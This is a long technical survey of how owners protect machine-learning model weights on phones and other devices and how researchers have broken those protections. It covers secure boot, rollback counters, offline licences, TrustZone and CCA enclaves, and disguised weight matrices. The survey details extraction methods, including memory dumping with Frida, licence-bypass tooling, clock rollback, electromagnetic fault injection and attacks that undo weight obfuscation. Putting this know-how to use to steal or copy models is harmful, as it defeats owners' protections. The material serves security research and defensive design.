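This program runs first when the machine starts. It uses a public key fixed in the hardware to check the signature on the boot loader, the software that starts the operating system, and runs the boot loader only if the signature is valid. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way, the operating system checks the X-ray application, and the application checks the module's manifest. The OpenSSF standard covers only this last check and relies on the software beneath it being trustworthy.

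If all the checks succeed, the application passes the encrypted content key to the security chip, which decrypts it. Some chips decrypt the key only if the machine has started with approved software. The application then decrypts the weights, compares their hash with the one in the manifest and loads them into memory.

The company that makes the X-ray machine can control this whole chain, but the developer of a phone app can't, because the phone's maker decides which operating systems will start, and some makers let users install their own. Secure boot checks software only when it starts, so a flaw in a properly signed operating system can still give a user administrator access later, when the decrypted weights are in memory.

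### What happens once the weights are in memory

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, tested how well encryption protects models on phones. They collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and searched their files for machine-learning software and models. Encrypted data looks random, so they scored each model file's randomness on a scale with a maximum of 8 and treated files that scored at least 7.99 as encrypted.

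The study found 1,468 apps with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) had no encryption, so anyone could get the model by downloading and unpacking the app. The other apps encrypted at least some of their models. Encryption was more common on the two Chinese stores, where 66% and 59% of the apps with models used it, compared with 26% on Google Play.

The researchers then attacked the encrypted models with Frida, a common tool for inspecting and changing apps as they run. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, and the decrypted copy usually stays in ordinary memory until the app has finished with it. Sun and colleagues intercepted the instruction that releases this memory and saved the contents before it ran, so they did not have to break the encryption or find the key.

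The researchers tried 82 apps but could start the machine-learning function in only 29, partly because many of the others were banking or loan apps that required a local account. They obtained models from 18 of those 29, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%. The 29 aren't a random sample, since the researchers favoured popular models on the Chinese stores. Developers often license the same model from the same supplier, so the attack affected 347 apps when others with the same models and protection are counted.

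Adding more encryption didn't help. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the researchers found the unencrypted models in memory. Another app left its malware-detection model unencrypted and encrypted the list of features that the model takes as input, hoping nobody could use the model without it. The researchers recovered the list by intercepting the function that decrypted it.

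The researchers deliberately kept the attack simple, and it needed only a phone the attacker owned and freely available software. Five of the 12 companies they warned replied. Two of the five had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for hardware that could protect them. A secure enclave could do so, but enclaves are harder to use with a GPU, and 54% of the apps used a GPU.

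### Later surveys of phones and browsers

Later research suggests that the problem has persisted. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Searching the app packages was enough to extract 49% of all models, or 34% when each distinct model was counted once. Sun and colleagues had found that 4,254 of 6,522 models (65%) were unencrypted. The lower 2024 figures may reflect some improvement, but the two teams collected different apps and measured success differently.

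The 2024 study also found that attacks on memory often failed on real apps, even when they had worked in the laboratory. Sun and colleagues' attacks also failed on 11 of the 29 apps whose models they could start. Owners who encrypt their models can't safely rely on such failures, though, since one successful attacker can give the weights to everyone else.

Some developers rely on unusual file formats instead of encryption. Mobile software often compiles a model into a form that can only produce answers, which makes the model harder to read or retrain. Two tools from 2024 largely reverse this. REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models from TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, into ordinary editable models. REDLC rebuilt 18 common models from compiled programs with 99% accuracy.

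Recovering a model in this way also makes it easier to fool. Attacks that used REOM's converted models to calculate small changes to an input produced a wrong answer 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that used only the models' answers. This matters for apps that verify identity. In Sun and colleagues' sample, 872 apps used a model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, and one such model appeared in 81 of them.

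Developers now also run language models inside web browsers, often in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs on a web page. Browsers isolate these programs to protect the user's computer, but this doesn't protect the model from the user, who controls the browser and can inspect its files and memory.

One app in Sun and colleagues' study recognised printed text with a model that ran in an embedded browser window. The app encrypted both the model and the JavaScript program that decrypted it. The researchers' standard extraction method failed because the program handled memory differently, so they saved the app's entire working memory while the model was running and found the weights there.

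### Rolling back to an old version

An owner who finds a flaw in a module can release a fixed version. Suppose version 4 of the X-ray module leaves a decrypted copy of the weights in a temporary file, and version 5 deletes the file. A clinic that wants the weights can reinstall version 4. Its signature is still valid because the owner issued that version and nobody has altered it.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't prevent this. They limit how long someone could misuse a certificate to sign new models. But Sigstore lets recipients verify a signature at any time after the certificate expires, because otherwise every model would become unverifiable within minutes of its release.

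The usual defence against installing an older module is a version number and a counter that can only go up. The owner puts the version number in the configuration file, which the signed manifest already covers. After installing version 5, the machine sets the counter to 5, and its software then rejects any module with a lower number. The counter has to be in the security chip because, if it were on the storage drive, the clinic could copy the drive before the update and restore that copy afterwards, which would also reset the counter.

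The operating system needs the same protection, since an old version with a known flaw could let a clinic read the memory of an up-to-date module. Raising the counter also prevents the owner from going back to version 4 if version 5 turns out to misread scans. The owner would have to reissue the old weights as version 6, with the temporary file removed.

### Revocation and offline licences

Sometimes the owner wants to stop one machine from running the model, because someone has stolen it or the clinic has stopped paying. If the machine is online, its software can request permission from the owner's server whenever it loads the model. For a machine in a village without a network, the owner can instead issue a time-limited licence, a signed file that names the machine, the module and the expiry time. The software checks the licence before it requests the content key from the chip, and removes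 the decrypted weights from memory when the licence expires.

For example, the machine connects at 9:00 on Monday, receives a 7-day licence and leaves for the village. If the owner revokes the machine at 10:00, it can't receive the revocation, so the model can keep running for another 6 days and 23 hours, until the licence expires at 9:00 the following Monday. If the owner revokes the machine at 9:00 on Sunday instead, the model can run for one more day. The longest possible delay is 7 days.

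Renewing the licence more often lengthens this delay on average. A revoked machine that goes offline keeps working for 6 to 7 days if it renewed daily, and for 3.5 days on average if it renewed only when its licence ran out. Daily renewal mainly helps a paying clinic, whose machine can lose its connection at any moment and still work for at least 6 days. To stop revoked machines sooner, the owner has to issue shorter licences. A one-day licence stops them within a day, but it also stops a paying clinic's machine after a day without a network.

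The licence also depends on the machine's clock. If a clinic can set the clock back, the licence never runs out. The software can record the latest time the clock has shown and stop if the clock later shows an earlier one. The clinic can get around this by setting the clock to the recorded time before each session, so that the licence runs down only while the machine is in use. A seven-day licence (168 hours) would then last 84 days at two hours of use a day. A clock that the clinic can't change, inside the security chip, prevents this.

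Commercial licences have often been much looser. In 2020, according to Sun and colleagues, the Chinese company Face++ charged app developers $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices, and it had no control over which devices used the licence. A licence for one face-analysis product that required each device to check in online cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices. Developers often put the licence file in the app without protecting it, and the researchers found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence. Twelve companies used the same one. Naming the machine in a signed licence prevents this kind of sharing, as long as the software checks the licence.

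An attacker who controls the device may be able to skip the check. DeMistify, a 2024 tool that Tsiatsikas and colleagues also review, finds the parts of an app that run its model and writes a script to operate them directly, bypassing restrictions such as licence verification. It reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. A clinic that has copied the unencrypted weights from memory doesn't need the app, and the owner can't revoke that copy.

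## Running a whole model inside a device's secure hardware

Most phones have some memory that their operating system can't read, so an attacker who controls the operating system can't simply copy decrypted weights from it. Phone makers use this memory for small jobs, such as checking the user's identity or protecting rented films, but researchers have run whole language models in it.

### TrustZone's two worlds

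Arm, whose processor designs dominate the phone market, calls the technology TrustZone. It divides a device into a normal world, which runs Android or another full operating system along with the user's apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs. A processor core works in one world at a time and switches through the monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the chip. One hardware controller blocks the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory, and another controls which world can use each peripheral, including the accelerator.

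Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, describes the secure world as a single, fixed-size domain that typically belongs to the platform's vendor. An app developer therefore can't simply install a model there. Vendors also limit what the secure world can do, because flaws in such privileged software have led to serious attacks. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) lists among these limits a lack of GPU access and, in the open-source secure operating system OP-TEE, a memory size of 32 MB. Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, takes up about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, about 250 times as much.

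Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, measured how much memory and startup time Llama-3-8B would need in the secure world without special optimizations. The model needs 8.4 GB while it runs, so permanently reserving that memory would take up over a third of the total even on a 24 GB phone. The phone could instead allocate the memory only when the user enters a prompt. But TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block. Linux scatters programs' data across memory, so it must first move some of that data to free up a block, which takes up to 4.2 seconds. Starting the software, reading the weights from storage and decrypting them bring the total to 11.6 seconds before the model can start processing the prompt.

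The other difficulty is the accelerator, in this case a neural processing unit (NPU). Its driver, the software that operates it, runs in the normal world, where apps use the NPU for tasks such as recognising objects in photos. Without the NPU, the main processor took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens. Moving the driver into the secure operating system would add about 60,000 lines of code to the existing 17,000, and any of the added lines could contain a flaw.

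### How TZ-LLM loads the weights

TZ-LLM keeps the encrypted weights in the phone's ordinary storage. A hardware-protected key encrypts the model's key, and only the secure operating system can decrypt the model's key.

When the user enters a prompt, the secure operating system requests a block of memory from Linux and checks that it is adjacent to the block the model already has. Linux reads some of the encrypted weights directly into the new block. The normal world can still read the block at this stage, but this is harmless because the weights are encrypted. The secure operating system then closes the block to the normal world. Once the block is closed, the program that runs the model decrypts the weights and uses checksums to detect any that Linux has altered.

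Loading all 8 GB before starting would still be slow, so TZ-LLM computes with the first layer while it fetches the next ones. This works because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. When several tasks are waiting for the main processor, TZ-LLM first does any computation that is ready. If none is, it prepares the weights that the model will need soonest. After answering, it gives memory back from the end of the block as other apps need it, so the first layers can stay decrypted in secure memory and the next answer starts sooner.

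This works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. TZ-LLM loads every part anyway.

### Sharing the accelerator

Wang and colleagues split the NPU's driver between Linux and the secure world. The full driver stays in Linux and handles scheduling and power. The secure world gets about 1,000 lines of code, enough to start a job and detect when it has finished.

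For each secure job, the secure driver puts an empty job in the ordinary queue. When that job's turn comes, Linux hands the NPU to the secure driver. The driver cuts off the normal world's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If it allowed this earlier, an ordinary job still running could copy the weights. When the secure job is done, the driver returns the NPU to Linux. It also numbers the secure jobs so Linux can't repeat them or run them in the wrong order.

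The model's owner has to trust the hardware, the monitor, the secure operating system, the small NPU driver and the program that runs the model (an extended version of the open-source llama.cpp), but not Linux, the apps or other programs in the secure world. A flaw in the program that runs the model is the most worrying because the weights are in its memory, even though the secure operating system would stop an attacker from using the flaw to reach other secure programs.

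TZ-LLM adds 112 lines of code to the secure operating system and 364 to Linux. These changes are small, but making them requires the cooperation of whoever supplies the phone's system software.

### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor and 16 GB of memory. They used four models, from TinyLlama (1.0 GB) to Llama-3-8B (7.9 GB), and filled much of the remaining memory so that Linux would have to move a lot of data. The table shows the range across the models, with delays measured on three sets of realistic prompts.

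| TZ-LLM compared with | Delay to first token | Generation speed |
|---|---|---|
| TrustZone without the NPU or overlapped loading | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| No protection, weights read from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| No protection, weights already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two sets; overhead of 2.5–3.7× on the third, which has shorter prompts | 1.3–4.9% slower |

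The comparison with weights read from storage is the most useful, since few people would let a model occupy half their phone's memory all day. In that comparison, the extra delay varied with the prompt's length. It was 2.5–22.3% for 32 tokens, 22.2–55.3% for 128 and 10.2–15.2% for 512. The device mostly waits for storage with a short prompt and mostly computes with a long one, and it can move and decrypt data while it does either. With a medium prompt, the main processor becomes the bottleneck.

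Other apps also slow down a little. Scores on Geekbench, a common performance test, fell by up to 6.7% while TZ-LLM was processing a prompt.

Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so a cold boot attack could expose the weights. They also exclude side channels, although they discuss two that TZ-LLM introduces. These expose to Linux how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes, which may reveal the model's architecture but not its weights.

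### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's newer design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), adds two worlds to the existing two, one for realms, which are confidential virtual machines, and one for the monitor. CCA controls access to memory in small pages, so a realm doesn't need an unbroken block and can grow as large as the device's free memory allows. The normal world still allocates memory and processor time to a realm but can't read its contents. The secure world can't read them either, so the model's owner no longer has to trust the phone maker's software there.

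In the procedure that Abdollahi and colleagues tested in 2025, the device starts a realm from a public image that contains no secrets. The realm connects to the model owner's server and sends an attestation. If the owner accepts it, the server sends the whole model over an encrypted connection. The image can include an expiry date or a maximum number of answers, after which the realm shuts down. Because each new realm has to download the model, this procedure wouldn't suit a portable X-ray machine that a clinic switches on in a village with no network.

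Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models, from 9 MB to 1,169 MB, in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine, both on Arm's simulator. They report that the realm needed 17% to 22% more instructions, though their counts for GPT2-large (76.4 billion in the realm and 62.2 billion outside it) give 23%. The simulator doesn't accurately model delays such as waiting for memory, so they make no claim about the overhead on real hardware.

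A year later, some of the same researchers timed realms on a physical board. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, state that no hardware with CCA is commercially available yet, so they used an open-source prototype on a Radxa Rock 5B. They put a language model in one realm and an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks, in another. Realms added 4.1% to 5.1% overhead compared with ordinary programs on the same board. With Llama-3.2-1B, a 773 MB model, a chatbot's reply took 290 seconds instead of 278. Both times are long, but the board is slower than a modern phone and the model ran without an accelerator.

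A planned extension to CCA will let realms use accelerators. Arm describes a Fujitsu server processor, MONAKA, that extends a realm's protection to accelerators. Phones would need similar hardware before a realm could use the NPU as TZ-LLM does. Both CCA studies exclude physical and side-channel attacks.

### When the model is larger than the enclave

Intel's SGX has a much tighter memory limit. In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis ran eight models, mostly image classifiers, on a PC with the first version of SGX. An enclave there has about 100 MB of usable memory, and their software takes up 59 MB of it. If a model doesn't fit in the rest, the processor encrypts part of the enclave's contents, moves it to ordinary memory and brings it back when needed. The largest model, at 451 MB, took 3.65 times as long to produce an answer as it did without SGX.

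That figure applies only when the model is already in memory. Reading and decrypting the larger models for each request multiplied the time by a further 3.84 to 6.2. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis recovered most of the added time by cutting each model into pieces and loading them in turn, much as TZ-LLM does with layers. The largest model needed 77 pieces and ran 4.04 times faster than when loaded whole. This is of limited use to an owner today, because Intel has deprecated SGX on consumer devices.

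### What an owner with a laboratory can still do

None of these experiments used a phone that people can buy. The largest protected model was just under 8 GB and ran on a board with 16 GB of memory. The 800 MB X-ray model is well within the range of sizes tested. Mistral's leaked model is far larger than any model tested, and wouldn't fit in an ordinary phone's memory even at 4 bits per weight.

The designs also assume that the device starts correctly, but someone with the right equipment can interfere with the start-up process. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a chip in many Android phones. The researchers removed the phone's circuit board, held a coil above the chip, and fired an electromagnetic pulse as the start-up program checked whether they were allowed to write to a memory address. If the timing was right, the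 processor failed to enforce the check, and they could run their own code with the highest privileges before Android started. They could try about once a second, and 0.1% to 1% of attempts succeeded, so the attack would take 2 to 17 minutes on average.

Ledger sells hardware wallets for cryptocurrency and benefits when people distrust phones, but MediaTek didn't dispute the result. It replied that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip. A software update can't remove the weakness, because the start-up program is in permanent memory. NCC Group's *There’s a Hole in Your SoC* describes a similar attack on another MediaTek chip. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), researchers used cheap equipment to disturb the power supply of NVIDIA's Tegra X2 and extracted keys that decrypt the software it loads later in start-up.

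On a phone with TZ-LLM, an attacker with this level of control could probably start an altered secure operating system that decrypts the weights and saves them, although Ledger didn't try to steal a model. CCA has the same weak point, because its monitor can read the memory of all four worlds. Ledger recommends keeping secrets in a secure element, a separate chip designed to resist such attacks. That can protect a key, but the main processor and the NPU still need the decrypted weights.

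Ledger took about three months to develop the attack, from February to early May 2025. A competitor might well think that effort worthwhile for a model that cost millions to train, and would need to succeed on only one phone.

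## Splitting a model between secure hardware and an untrusted accelerator

TZ-LLM keeps a whole model in secure memory and still uses the device's accelerator, but only because its designers could change the system software. A model owner who can't do that can either run the model slowly inside the enclave or do most of the arithmetic on an accelerator that the attacker can read. Researchers have published several schemes that use the accelerator but disguise the weights first, and other researchers have since broken most of the disguises they examined closely. Servers can avoid the problem by using GPUs with their own protection, but phones and most laptops don't have such accelerators.

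### What the enclave keeps

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying an input by a matrix of weights. The operations between these multiplications, such as rescaling the numbers or setting negative ones to zero, take little computation and involve few weights or none. The enclave performs these smaller operations and gives the multiplications to the accelerator.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange between the enclave and the accelerator for a weight matrix $W$. The enclave turns $W$ into a disguised matrix $\widetilde{W}$ and puts it in ordinary memory. For each input $X$, the accelerator computes $X\widetilde{W}$ and returns the result. The enclave uses its secret key to recover $XW$, carries out the operations that need little computation, and sends out the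 next input.

The true product has to stay inside the enclave. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who sees a layer's inputs and its true outputs can solve a set of linear equations for the weights. Many of the matrices in BERT-Base, a small language model that researchers often use for tests, are 768 by 768. For one of these, 768 independent inputs and their outputs are enough to determine all 589,824 weights.

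### Why a fully random mask is useless

The obvious disguise is to add a different random number to every weight. If $R$ is the matrix of random numbers, the accelerator computes

$$X(W + R) = XW + XR$$

and the enclave subtracts $XR$. This hides the weights very well. But the enclave has to compute $XR$ itself, and $R$ is as large as $W$. With the BERT-Base matrix, that takes 589,824 multiplications for each row of the input, exactly as many as computing $XW$ directly. The enclave might as well have done the original job and left the accelerator out of it.

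A mask is therefore useful only if removing it takes the enclave much less computation than calculating the product. This requires some regular pattern in the mask, which an attacker can look for.

### Four cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found that they all disguise the weights with one or more of four operations.

| Disguise | Effect on the weight matrix | How the enclave undoes it | Schemes that use it |
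|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask, $S$ | Changes a few of the weights | Subtracts $XS$, which takes few multiplications | NNSplitter (2023) |
| Low-rank mask, $L$ | Adds multiples of a few secret vectors to the columns | Subtracts $XL$, computed with two thin matrices | LoRO (2025) |
| Column scaling, $D$ | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each column of the result by that number | Soter (2022), TSQP (2025) |
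| Permutation, $P$ | Shuffles the columns | Puts the columns of the result back in order | TransLinkGuard (2024) |

All four require very little computation. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights, which would be 12 numbers in the BERT-Base matrix. A low-rank mask saves work in the same way as the low-rank adapters used in fine-tuning. With two secret vectors, the enclave does 3,072 multiplications per row of input instead of 589,824.

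A designer can combine the operations, but Zhou and colleagues prove that every practical combination amounts to

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)DP$$

Adding more layers of the same disguises doesn't produce a new kind of protection. Two shuffles in a row are just another shuffle, for example, and two low-rank masks add up to one with a few more secret vectors. An attack on the general form therefore threatens every scheme in the table.

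### How the columns give the model away

A small example shows what scaling and shuffling leave exposed. Suppose the owner's secret matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & -3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The enclave multiplies the three columns by 2, 3 and 5, then moves the last column to the front:

$$WDP = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 2 & 12 \\ -5 & 4 & 0 \\ 10 & 4 & -9 \end{pmatrix}$$

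For the input (1, 0, 2), the accelerator returns (30, 10, −6). The enclave puts these numbers back in order as (10, −6, 30) and divides them by 2, 3 and 5 to get (5, −2, 6), the same result the original matrix would have given.

Each column can be pictured as an arrow in space. The first column of the disguised matrix, (10, −5, 10), is five times as long as the third column of $W$, (2, −1, 2), but points in the same direction. Scaling changes only an arrow's length and shuffling changes only its place in the matrix, so its direction stays the same.

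To exploit this, the attacker needs something to compare the arrows with. Many owners provide it by fine-tuning a public model, as Mistral did with Llama 2 for the model that leaked. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the public version might be

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0.2 & -1 \\ 1.9 & -3 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The usual measure of how closely two arrows align is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The disguised column (10, −5, 10) has similarities of 0.45, 0.12 and 0.999 to the three public columns, so it clearly belongs in the third position. Comparing the two matching columns' lengths then suggests a scaling factor of 5.2, close to the true 5. With hundreds of rows instead of three, unrelated arrows tend to be nearly at right angles, so the right match is even easier to spot.

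TransLinkGuard relies on shuffling each layer's weights in a secret order. This stops a thief who doesn't try to undo the shuffling. When Zhou and colleagues used the shuffled weights unchanged as the starting point for copies, the copies averaged only 41.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for copies that started from the public model.

An attacker who matches the columns first does much better. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 conference paper *Game of Arrows* showed that five widely adopted schemes leave the columns' directions intact. Its attack, ArrowMatch, uses each column's direction to find its place, then uses the protected model's answers to adjust the lengths.

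### Recognising the public base model

The owner might not disclose which public model they started from, but the attacker can usually find out. The disguised matrices have the same dimensions as the originals, and the operations on the accelerator are visible, so the attacker can rule out every public model with a different architecture. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker then uses existing fingerprinting methods to identify the right model among those that remain.

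Liu and colleagues devised a simple test for choosing between models of the same shape. For each disguised column, they measured how much better the best match in the candidate was than the second best, then averaged the differences over all the columns. When they tried this on a protected model they had fine-tuned from GPT-2, GPT-2 scored 0.805 and a separately trained model with the same architecture scored 0.009.

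The attack fails if the attacker chooses the wrong base model. With the separately trained model, Liu and colleagues put only 0.09% of the columns in the right place, and their copy was right 51.8% of the time on a task with two possible answers. An owner who trains a model from scratch and never releases an early version is therefore better protected against this attack, because the attacker has nothing to match the columns against.

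### ArrowCloak and its shared direction

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows. Before shuffling, the enclave scales each column $w_i$ by a secret number $p_i$ and adds a secret multiple of one vector $v$:

$$\overline{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Every column now points in a new direction, and ArrowMatch does little better than an attacker who can't see the weights. To correct the result, the enclave computes $Xv$ once and subtracts the right multiple of it from each column. For the 72 protected matrices in BERT-Base, Liu and colleagues report that this correction takes 0.20% of the arithmetic needed to do all the multiplications in the enclave.

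In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published ArrowRevelio, an attack on ArrowCloak. It exploits the fact that every column of the matrix contains some of the same vector $v$. Changing the direction of every column requires a large $v$, which makes $v$ the strongest pattern in the matrix. The attack can therefore estimate its direction with singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding a matrix's dominant direction. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured the error, the estimate was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.

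An attacker who knows that direction can ignore it and match the columns by what remains. The attacker then subtracts the mask from the disguised column. This keeps the rest of that column instead of replacing it with the public one, so the copy retains most of what the owner added in fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, and recovered the correct position of at least 99.92% of the columns in each. The three copied classifiers gave the same output as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The copied image generators produced images with the same main subject as those from the originals, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed.

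The attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds. It needed no training data and no questions to the protected model.

ArrowCloak's designers also gave a mathematical argument for its security. They presented recovering the weights as a case of learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. This problem underlies much of modern cryptography.

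Liu and colleagues show that the security argument for ArrowCloak runs in the wrong direction. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving learning with errors, its designers had to show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem. They showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a similar form, which is also true of some easy problems. *MOSAIC*, a July 2026 preprint by Chiang and colleagues, had already identified a flaw in the same argument but did not attack the scheme.

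Adding more secret vectors helps but has a drawback. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results with BERT-Base on a task with two possible answers.

| Secret vectors | Copy gives the same answer as the original | Enclave's correction work, compared with doing all the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the attacker's copy performs no better than guessing, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the accelerator, which is the same problem the fully random mask has. Using 256 vectors still increases the enclave's work greatly, and the attacker still gets a partly working copy.

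### Noise that repeats

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes another weakness in TransLinkGuard, which doesn't depend on a public base model.

Once in each layer, the enclave must rearrange the activations to match the secret order of the next matrix. If it sent them to the accelerator without masking them, the attacker could compare them with the original activations and work out the order. The enclave therefore adds random noise $m$ before rearranging them. After the accelerator multiplies the noisy activations by $W$, the enclave subtracts the effect of the noise, $mW$.

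Computing $mW$ for new noise is a full-size multiplication, which the enclave was supposed to avoid. Saini and colleagues measured the delay using LLaMA-3 8B on a server with Intel's SGX. With new noise each time, the system took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt.

The shortcut is to prepare some noise in advance. At startup, the enclave creates, say, 10 noise vectors and stores the effect of each. For every input, it mixes the vectors in new random proportions, then mixes the stored effects in the same proportions to get the correction. This cuts the wait for the first token to 3.61 seconds and reduces the memory the enclave needs for each layer's noise from 224 MB to about 0.7 MB.

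The mixtures look random, but they all combine the same 10 vectors. In LLaMA-3 8B, the noise therefore moves the activations in only 10 of 14,336 dimensions and leaves the others untouched. An attacker with enough samples can work out which directions are noisy, filter them out, and read the secret order from the rest.

The attack failed with fewer than 10 samples of the noise and always worked with 10. Recovering this order took about 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, and at that rate all 32 layers would take about 3.3 hours. The copy is exact, and it scored the same 82.34% as the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected model that paying customers use.

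Storing more noise vectors only delays the attack, because the attack time grows in proportion to their number. Memory also limits how many the enclave can store. An enclave with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 vectors per layer for this model, and fewer in practice because it needs memory for other things.

The researchers ran the attacks on their own simulations of the protocols. They also assumed that TransLinkGuard uses noise prepared in advance. Saini and colleagues argue that any practical version would have to, and the 187-second wait makes their argument convincing for this hardware.

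The same shortcut undermines a safeguard in Soter and TSQP. Their enclaves check the accelerator's work by hiding test inputs with known answers among the real ones. Soter makes the tests by mixing 10 stored vectors, so an attacker who controls the device can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify all the other results unnoticed, although this doesn't copy the model. ShadowNet, an earlier scheme for image models, and SLIP, which splits the weights into two parts, also mask activations and later subtract the effect of the mask. Saini and colleagues did not test their attack on either.

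### Collapse

Designers often change the secret scaling, shuffling and low-rank mask every few rounds so that an attacker can't gradually collect information about any one set. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack that exploits these changes.

Each change puts another disguised version of the same matrix in ordinary memory. The versions differ only in their disguise, so what they share comes from the model. Collapse compares at least four versions to line up their columns and remove the low-rank masks. It then uses the public base model to find the columns' original order and the likely positions of weights that a sparse mask has altered. Finally, it trains the reconstructed model on a small set of labelled examples.

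The attacker gets these examples by querying the protected model. Zhou and colleagues capped their number at 1% of the original training set's size, or about 670 for SST-2, a collection of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. Collapse therefore relies mainly on stealing weights and uses a little imitation at the end to correct the remaining errors.

They tested it on BERT-Base, the image classifier ViT-Base, and the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies over 10 combinations of model and task. The attacker had the same small set of examples in every case.

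| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Weights disguised by NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised by TSQP | 90.5% |
| Weights disguised by TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights with all four disguises at once | 90.0% |
| The true weights, stolen outright | 91.1% |
| The public base model only | 62.5% |

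By this measure, ArrowCloak's protection gives the owner an advantage of less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the small differences between schemes mean little, but the gap between 90% and 62.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

All the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of answers. A copy that classifies film reviews well might still write noticeably worse text than the original, and the experiments don't test this. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion in the largest model that TZ-LLM protected. A chest-scan model that chooses between diagnoses is much closer to what the experiments tested.

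Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets more often can make the weights easier to recover. But never changing them doesn't solve the problem, because ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised version of each matrix.

### Mixing the columns

Collapse works because each column of the disguised matrix still comes from a single column of the original. Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns together in pairs. In the small example above, the enclave could expose the first column plus twice the third, which is (5, 0, 6) and points in the direction of neither. Their full defence mixes the rows as well and keeps the sparse and low-rank masks:

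$$\widetilde{W} = M_X^{-1}(W + L + S)M_W$$

The mixing matrices $M_X$ and $M_W$ each have only a few nonzero entries per column, so the enclave can apply and undo them with little computation. The enclave also applies $M_X$ to the input, which cancels the $M_X^{-1}$ on the left.

Against this defence, copies made with Collapse averaged 62.2% over nine combinations of model and task. The public base model alone averaged 62.4% on the same nine, so on average the disguised weights gave the attacker no benefit. Individual results varied more. With the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, the copy reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for the public model. With ViT-Base, the copy reached only 53.4%, compared with 68.4% for the public model. A sensible attacker would discard the disguised weights in that case and use the public model, so the copy's lower score doesn't amount to extra protection.

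The main limitation, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that they ran the existing attack without adapting it to the new defence. They do not claim that the defence is secure in general. An adapted attack might, for example, look for pairs of public columns that together explain a disguised one. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but it held up for only about a year.

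An earlier scheme, GroupCover (2024), mixes larger groups of columns, chosen partly by how similar the columns are. Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the public base model to guess which columns belong together. Choosing the groups at random would avoid that particular weakness.

### The cost of going back and forth

Zhou and colleagues also timed a prototype on one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks. With ArrowCloak, the block took about 923 milliseconds.

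| Step | Time with ArrowCloak |
|---|---|
| Disguising the data | 67 ms |
| Moving data between the enclave and the GPU | 390 ms |
| Computing on the GPU | 6 ms |
| Recovering the true results in the enclave | 461 ms |

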